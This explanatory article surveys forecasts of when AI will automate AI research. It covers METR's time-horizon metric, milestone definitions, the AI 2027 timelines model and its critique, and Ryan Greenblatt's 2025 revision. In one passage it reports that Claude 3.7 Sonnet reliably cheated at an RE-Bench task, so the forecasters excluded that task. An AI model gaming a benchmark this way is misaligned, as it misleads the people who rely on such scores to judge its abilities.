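# Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, and how forecasters revise them

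## What a timeline forecast states and which milestones it uses

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first reaches a defined capability. People have made such forecasts for decades, usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost any mental task people can. Since 2025 a small group of forecasters has focused on the narrower question of when AI will automate AI research, and has published dated probabilities for that milestone and for the stages before and after it. They publicly moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The automation they are forecasting has already begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on the subject, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipelines of the leading AI companies.

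Most of these forecasts come from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a five-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and joined OpenAI the next year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right, with errors such as placing American chip export restrictions in mid-2024 when they came in late 2022. Alexander also helped to write *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland started from much later dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he wrote that in 2021 he gave even odds of AGI by 2060, and explained that he used to assume that people who go into AI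 safety are selected for expecting AGI soon. Brendan Halstead works with them on the project's forecasting model.

In June 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described himself as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. By late November, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, listed him among its technical staff. Many of these forecasts rely on METR's measurements. Greenblatt had already advised on the scoring method in METR's main paper on those measurements, and Lifland had reviewed a draft. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with no ties to each other would be.

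### Mode, median and the chance by a given year

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster spreads belief about some milestone as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 85% |
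| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, is mid-2030. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 is 30%. One newspaper could truthfully report that the forecaster considers 2028 the most likely year, and another that the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2029. Readers would think the two reports described different people's forecasts.

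Something similar happened in January 2026. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared the mode of its old forecast with a date from its new model, which made the revision look larger than it was. The new date was also easy to misread, because a model of this kind has many uncertain settings, and running it once with every setting at its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied settings. Either date may differ from what the forecaster believes, so the project also publishes an all-things-considered forecast, in which each forecaster adjusts the model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland tends to move the coding date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

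Timeline forecasts are usually skewed like the one in the table, with a long tail of late dates. A milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive decades later than expected if investment falls sharply or current methods stop improving. Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had its median in mid-2032, its 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and its 90th percentile more than fifty years later, in 2085.

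Because of this shape, even an uneventful year moves the forecast. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the forecaster drops the first row of the table and scales up the rest, which moves the median from the middle to the end of 2030 even if no other view changes. The spread may widen too. When asked whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty, the AI Futures Project said that on average it should, but that evidence for later dates could make its forecasts less certain, because the uncertainty would be spread over more years of the tail.

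Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's does not reliably give the median time between them. Suppose two consecutive stages of work each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for finishing the pair is eleven years. Subtraction would suggest that the second stage typically takes ten years, although its median is one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt's medians for two milestones were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them, given that the earlier one arrives before 2035, was only about 1.75 years. He also warned that his dates mostly do not account for aggressive government action to slow AI down, a condition that headlines omit.

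### The milestones

An even-odds date means little unless the forecaster defines the event. People mean different things by "AGI", so these forecasters define events by what a company would give up or how much work AI could take over. The table lists the main milestones in rough order of difficulty. Superhuman Coder comes from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, and full automation of AI research comes from Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project uses the others in its current model.

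| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI alone codes as productively as the company would if every coder matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and came in 30 copies. |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can carry out all the research and engineering of an AI company; dismissing every human would slow the work by only about 5%. |
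| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI researchers alone do at least as well as the company's human researchers would without AI, if each of them were as skilled as its best one. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | In almost every kind of mental work, AI matches or beats the leading human experts. |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. |

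The milestones compare AI with different groups. AC compares AI alone with human coders alone, so engineers may still be worth their salaries after it arrives. The AI Futures Project's definition also limits the automated coders to 5% of the company's computing power. Full automation is a stricter test of whether people still contribute, because it compares AI alone with AI and people working together. SAR, like AC, compares AI with people who have no AI, but it requires the AI to match a staff made up entirely of top researchers, so its place after full automation in the list is only approximate.

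The AI Futures Project uses TED-AI as its stand-in for AGI. To qualify, an AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. It does not have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Greenblatt worries in his post that this test is weaker than the project intends, and he also requires the AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

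A company whose AI writes all of its code while people still choose the experiments may or may not have an Automated Coder (AC). It depends on how much the company still needs its engineers, who may no longer write code but still spend their days specifying work, catching errors and stepping in when agents get stuck. If the company would lose more by dismissing them than by going back to coding without AI, it does not have an AC. If a researcher can describe an experiment and get working code back with no engineer involved, it probably does.

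An AI can qualify as an SC while people still choose the experiments, because the definition covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them. It must also be fast. An AI that replaces the engineering staff but works at their pace is an AC and falls far short of SC. Gaps in an AI's skills also count against it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* argues for judging each *AI 2027* milestone by the weakest skill it needs, because if 1% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most 100 times as fast.

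Full automation depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and at reading the results. If the AI has poor taste, dismissing the people who make these choices would slow the company by much more than 5%, and the company fails the test. It could still pass a weaker test, which Greenblatt takes from the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and calls parity. A company passes if it would do better to dismiss everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cheap and very fast coding might make up for mediocre choices. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%. The company has reached SAR only if its AI would choose as well as a staff of top researchers. In that case, the people still making the choices do so out of habit or caution.

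No company is likely to run any of these tests. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) asked how anyone would know that AC had arrived, since there may be no moment when a company clearly prefers to lose its engineers. Someone will have to estimate the answer from other evidence.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measurement. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a professional a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom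 code for graphics processors.

Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task, and for 21 tasks that nobody had timed the researchers estimated it. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

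$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are the two fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The steepness *β* determines how far the horizons at other success rates are from *h*. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). When *β* is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve makes it shorter still. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so a horizon means little unless its success rate is also given.

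A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Greenblatt points out that it fails mostly because some tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length, and less because of bad luck on a given task.

From 2019 to early 2025 the 50% horizon went from 2 seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-2, to 110 minutes, for its o3, and the fitted trend doubled every 207 days. If the doubling time stays constant, the extrapolation is one line:

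time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

If the present horizon is 4 hours and the doubling time is six months, a target of 128 hours is five doublings, or 30 months, away. Someone who thinks the milestone needs a horizon eight times longer, 1,024 hours, adds only three doublings, or 18 months. Someone who keeps the 128-hour target but thinks the doubling time is four months gets 20 months instead of 30. The forecast time is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the target, so a large disagreement about the target has a proportionally smaller effect on the forecast.

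Kwa and colleagues set their target at 167 hours, a month of human work. They got a central date of mid-2029 from the long-run trend and a date closer to 2027 from the 2024–2025 data alone. The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Several of the forecasters expect growth to be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

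### How faster research pulls later milestones closer

Forecasters often plot capability against effective compute rather than time, because the inputs to progress don't always grow at the same rate. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company trains a model on four times the compute, with methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

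Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human work. Coding uplift covers software engineers, and labor uplift covers researchers as a whole. For example, a coding uplift of 3 means that engineers with AI work three times as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, which forecasters call AI-driven acceleration. It is smaller because experiments also need computing power, and engineers who finish sooner still have to wait for the same chips.

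Because of that factor, the date of AGI depends heavily on when research is automated. Suppose that human researchers, at their present pace, would need six years to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to TED-AI. If AI has made overall progress four times as fast by then, the same step takes eighteen months, or less if the factor keeps growing. The effect starts before research is fully automated. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, so it sooner develops AI with better research taste, and that AI gets more out of each experiment. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), guessed that automating all of AI research would come three months to a year and a half after automating research engineering, and noted that AI's own work might shorten this gap greatly. How close together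 the later milestones fall depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies down until the company gets more computing power.

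## The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025

Kokotajlo's forecast moved furthest before 2023. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a chart of his past median forecasts for the year AGI would arrive: 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, 2029 in 2021, and 2027 by the end of 2022, after he had joined OpenAI. His median then stayed at 2027 until February 2025.

The early points are rough reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, from which the project guessed a median of about 2070. The 2030 figure was his median for a "point of no return", not the arrival of AGI, so part of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may come from a change in what he was forecasting. Lifland shortened his timelines later, moving from 2060 to 2050 in mid-2022, after AI did far better than he had predicted on two benchmarks, and then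 to 2038, 2035 and 2032 during 2024. He thinks he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines.

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits it with predicting chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning before answering), the use of more computing power when answering, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. The chip controls came earlier than he predicted. Astral Codex Ten lists two other misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he predicted had not arrived.

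The success of that scenario is limited evidence for its sequel, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond, but he stopped at 2026 because he "chickened out", as he wrote when introducing *AI 2027*. He had therefore shown that he could forecast ordinary progress in AI, while the sequel is mostly about what happens once AI does the research.

### What the scenario predicts

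Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In early 2026, AI assistants speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. By January 2027, a model named Agent-2 can triple the pace. In March 2027, the company has Agent-3, a Superhuman Coder (SC), and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

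The workforce of Agent-3 copies only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because extra coding labor brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Agent-3 also has weaker research taste than its human colleagues, so OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the copies. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so quadrupling the rate of algorithmic progress roughly doubles the overall rate.

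OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to build training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, progress reaches ten times its normal rate later in 2027, the company creates a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down.

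None of the authors had 2027 as a median when they published. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He added that slower gains from pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland's medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder (SC) and 2031 for AGI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about one chance in five that events go at least that quickly. The team kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely.

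### Two ways to date the Superhuman Coder

Lifland, Jurkovic and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch set out their forecasts in the scenario's timelines supplement. The forecasts assume no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption.

One of their methods extends METR's time-horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, to the horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic set that horizon at a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months was about right for real work by the best people, but he raised his target to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed are not the best in the field. Both used 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and its faster recent one.

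They were unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

months. With *T* at 4.5 and *d* at 0.9, the median inputs work out as follows, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

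| Target | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the choice of target. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years to the forecast with a constant doubling time but only eight months on the superexponential curve.

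The forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up its own development. In Lifland's version, algorithmic progress goes about 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the SC arrives. This speedup brings every date forward and makes even the "exponential" case bend upward when plotted against calendar time.

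The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one of the other two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could get in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Lifland's 80% range for when AI would saturate the benchmark ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

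| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

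Most of these figures are judgments with little data behind them. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing intermediate scores would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to check, then took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier steps would already have closed part of the gap. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to calculate the resulting range, 0.8 to 45 months, and kept it because it seemed about right. FutureSearch's median for the same gap was three times as high, because it doubted that AI would soon plan as well as people do without readily available feedback on its progress.

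The forecasters ran each method thousands of times with varied inputs. These are the medians and 80% ranges for the SC in the AI 2027 supplement:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | Aug 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | Dec 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

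All of their final forecasts were later than their models' results. Lifland, who trusted the gaps method more, still added over a year to its December 2028 median, mostly because he thought the factors it left out were more likely to slow progress than speed it up. In May he corrected both methods at the suggestion of a reader, Peter Johnson, which moved their medians to February 2029 and March 2030. The biggest correction was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

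The extended trend cannot have set the scenario's date. One author said in the discussion of *AI 2027* that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph. The gaps argument had more influence. It moved Kokotajlo's median, and early versions of the model helped bring Lifland's down to 2032.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the supplement. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even if AI does nothing to speed up research, and after that the formula no longer gives meaningful results.

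Those 45 months depend on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, but not on the starting horizon. A forecast that started from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The lower start adds about 36 doublings, which would take another 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, they delay Lifland's ten-year target by only eight months.

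The AI Futures Project replied in December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. On the starting point, it argued that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. The whole curve then shifts to later dates. This is a fair defense of the curve, but the date still depends on two estimates, the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each later doubling is. If the first doubling takes seven months, as on METR's long-run trend, and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 70 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one is only 5% shorter, it takes 90 months. In April the forecasters gave a range for the doubling time but fixed the shrinkage at 10%. Lifland began treating the shrinkage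 as uncertain in May.

titotal also argued that the data could not single out this curve. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's points almost equally well; one of them reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. The AI Futures Project accepted that many curves fit the past and that the recent speedup was weak evidence, and it rested its case on two conceptual arguments.

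METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever to exist. Lifland added that long projects rely heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI with the skills for a one-year project already has most of what it needs for a two-year one. The authors concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%.

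Neither argument shows that the bend begins at 15 minutes. Lifland tried to estimate from his own coding experience how hard successive doublings are, before checking what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. So titotal's objection to this particular curve is stronger than the broader doubt about superexponential growth.

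The critique also exposed a bug. When titotal ran the model backward, AI's effect on research speed in earlier years came out below 1, as if AI had slowed research. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the SC, which gives a speedup of 1.87 halfway. The code instead interpolated the whole speedup, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06. Fixing this made the median nine months later. Together with Johnson's corrections and some smaller ones by the authors, this fix moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

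The authors regard errors of this size as normal in a young field, and they rightly point out that 30% is still a substantial chance. But the median moved by 27 months when readers checked the code, so nobody could have used it to tell whether to expect the SC in 2027 or 2029.

The authors conceded several smaller points. They had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, and they agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. The scenario's time-horizon graph also did not come from the model, and Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new AI results near its curve as support for the forecast. The authors apologized and reported a further bug in the graph, but noted that its curve ran above the model's typical path for 2025, so comparing the new results with the model itself would have supported the forecast more.

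Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on such a model. A physicist would first want strong theory or a good match with past data, and titotal saw neither. Lifland responded with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The cost comes now and the benefit is spread over a whole career, so anyone who ignores AGI when choosing is in effect betting that it is far away. He thinks a flawed model plus judgment is better than judgment alone. Both sides recommend plans that work under great uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project adds that such plans should allow for AGI coming soon.

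The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The replacement model, released that December, has no RE-Bench step and starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. It keeps the superexponential formula, with a median shrinkage of 8%.

### A year in the title

Other critics objected to the title, because people who saw only the words "AI 2027" took them for a prediction that AGI would arrive that year and would see any later date from the authors as a retreat. The website's first footnote, which a commenter quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, did warn that the story was "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. As the commenter recalled, it did not give Kokotajlo's own median of 2028.

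Lifland's explanation of the project's purpose doesn't depend on the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. Such a scenario needs dates, which also let readers check it later, but the title didn't have to include one. Kokotajlo has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

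On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The note is accurate, but "somewhat longer" meant one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. Alexander's one chance in five would have been more informative. The note also came more than seven months after publication, and it did not prevent the newspaper errors of January 2026. The scenario's pace has held up better than critics of its title might have expected. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

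## Greenblatt's move to longer timelines in August 2025

On 20 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His revision uses only simple arithmetic and a few guesses, so it is easier to see which assumption produces the date than it was in the dispute over *AI 2027*, which was about the code of a simulation.

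### What he had expected of 2025

In late July, in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, Greenblatt listed several reasons he had seen at the start of the year why progress might be very fast. Companies were still using little computing power for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so they could scale it up quickly. OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to apply RL to long software tasks. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, might still bring good gains if recent large runs had gone wrong by accident.

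Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that, on that view, AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August. It might also have solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and 75% to 80% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run. At the 2025 pace, reaching 8 hours would take about eight months. But no release had brought a very large jump, and he suspected that the speedup was a one-time gain from OpenAI's o3, with growth since then closer to the old rate. METR's figures at the time were consistent with this, since the horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5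 in under four months, which implies a doubling time of about 200 days.

Greenblatt gave probabilities for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033. The probabilities for periods in the table come from subtracting one of his figures from the other.

| Full automation of AI research | View at the start of 2025 | View in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
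| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt's forecast for 2033 barely changed because steady progress through 2025 had two opposing effects. It made it less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4, and he saw a reasonable case that this should raise the chance of full automation by 2033. But it also made the very fast scenarios less likely, which he judged to outweigh the first effect.

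### The extrapolation to month-long tasks

Greenblatt's calculation aims at the point where AI completes month-long tasks 80% of the time, because he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around then. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdko reported when METR's results came out. A working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, and Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days:

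$$\log_2\frac{10{,}020}{25}\approx 8.65 \text{ doublings},\qquad 8.65\times 170 \text{ days}\approx 1{,}470 \text{ days}\approx 4.0 \text{ years}$$

That is August 2029, counting from GPT-5's release. METR's 95% confidence interval for the starting figure was 8 to 65 minutes, and that uncertainty alone means the date could fall anywhere from the end of 2028 to May 2030.

Requiring 80% reliability adds more than a year. At 50%, the same pace gives two-week tasks around the start of 2028 and month-long tasks in the middle of that year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows why 80% is so much harder to reach. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it always succeeded on the mixed third, it would complete only about two-thirds of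 the tasks, so to reach 80% it has to learn to do some that it now always fails.

The doubling time matters more than the starting point:

| Pace | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 | 135 days | October 2028 |
| Greenblatt's forecast | 170 days | August 2029 |
| Greenblatt's estimate for 2024 | 185 days | December 2029 |
| Longer-run trend | 210 days | July 2030 |

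None of these paces is fast enough to reach the target by the start of 2028, 864 days after Greenblatt published. Nine doublings in that time would require one every 96 days, the figure he gives, which is more than twice as fast as the longer-run trend. He put the chance of reaching the target by then at 25%, with a question mark, and wrote that in January he had thought it much more likely.

Greenblatt did not put much trust in a four-year extrapolation either. Growth in computing power will probably slow toward the end of the period, which would push the date back, while superexponential growth would bring it forward. He also thought METR's tasks might stop giving useful results beyond about 8 hours, so a 167-hour horizon refers to a hypothetical version of the test with longer and harder tasks. He doubted that anyone would have a good benchmark for horizons that long.

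### From month-long tasks to full automation

An AI that completes month-long benchmark tasks may still be far from replacing a company's research engineers. Greenblatt's median estimate for the time between these two milestones was around two years, and he thought it more likely than not that it would take over a year, even with AI speeding up the work. He then allowed another three months to a year and a half to get from automated research engineering to full automation of AI research.

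The two-year estimate is a judgment, but METR's own work gives reasons to expect a sizable gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start with little background. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for much longer work, which nobody has tested, a task that takes a contractor a month would take an experienced insider 9 to 33 hours. METR (2026) adds that most projects lasting months require collaboration, while none of its test tasks involve the AI working back and forth with a person.

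Adding up the central figures takes the forecast from August 2029 to August 2031 for research engineering, and to between November 2031 and February 2033 for full automation. Summing medians tends to give too early a date, so Greenblatt's 45% probability by the start of 2033 is about what his inputs support.

The 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 is harder to reconstruct. Greenblatt gave AI a 25% chance of handling month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and thought that even then it would be unlikely to reach full automation within a year. If "unlikely" means less than half the time, this path contributes at most about 12%. The remaining few points have to come from cases where AI first handles month-long tasks during 2028 and reaches full automation within months. These numbers are rough and the mismatch is small, but it does mean that part of the 15% rests on something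 other than the trend.

Greenblatt thought that most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 now required a large break from the trend. A breakthrough could cause one, but commenters on his July post disagreed widely about the odds. One guessed an 8% chance per year of an advance, such as models that keep learning after training, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. Another put the chance of such breakthroughs closer to 0.3% a year through 2027, because new designs take time to build into working systems.

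A commenter on the forum copy of the August Redwood Research post questioned the month-long threshold, arguing that AI with a shorter horizon might already speed up research greatly if a company used it to run many small experiments in parallel or paired it well with human researchers. The threshold is a convenient target for extrapolation, but Greenblatt offers no evidence that the speedup starts at a month-long horizon rather than a week-long one.

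### Where Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed

Greenblatt named two main disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo. One was about how soon superexponential growth would matter. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that it would shorten the average doubling time before AI reached month-long tasks to 85 days, half that of his 170-day trend. He put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. With 85-day doublings, AI would reach those tasks in August 2027, two years before Greenblatt's central date.

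Both expected each doubling to become easier once an AI has skills general enough to carry over to longer projects. Greenblatt argued that for people this happens with projects of around a few months. Someone who can manage a project of several months can use the same skills to manage one of several years, but someone who is good at day-long or week-long tasks can't necessarily manage a project of several months. He expected the change to come later for AI. He also thought that a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and METR's comparison of curves supports this. An exponential fitted METR's results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is one form of superexponential growth.

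Those results cover tasks of up to a few hours, but the dispute is about weeks and months. METR wrote in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how superexponential growth will be, and that there is little data on this. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that RL works against such growth because it becomes harder as tasks get longer. An AI practicing eight-month tasks might need more than two months to produce a single attempt. Greenblatt's low probability seems a fair reading of the data available in August 2025, but those data were not strong evidence against Kokotajlo's higher one.

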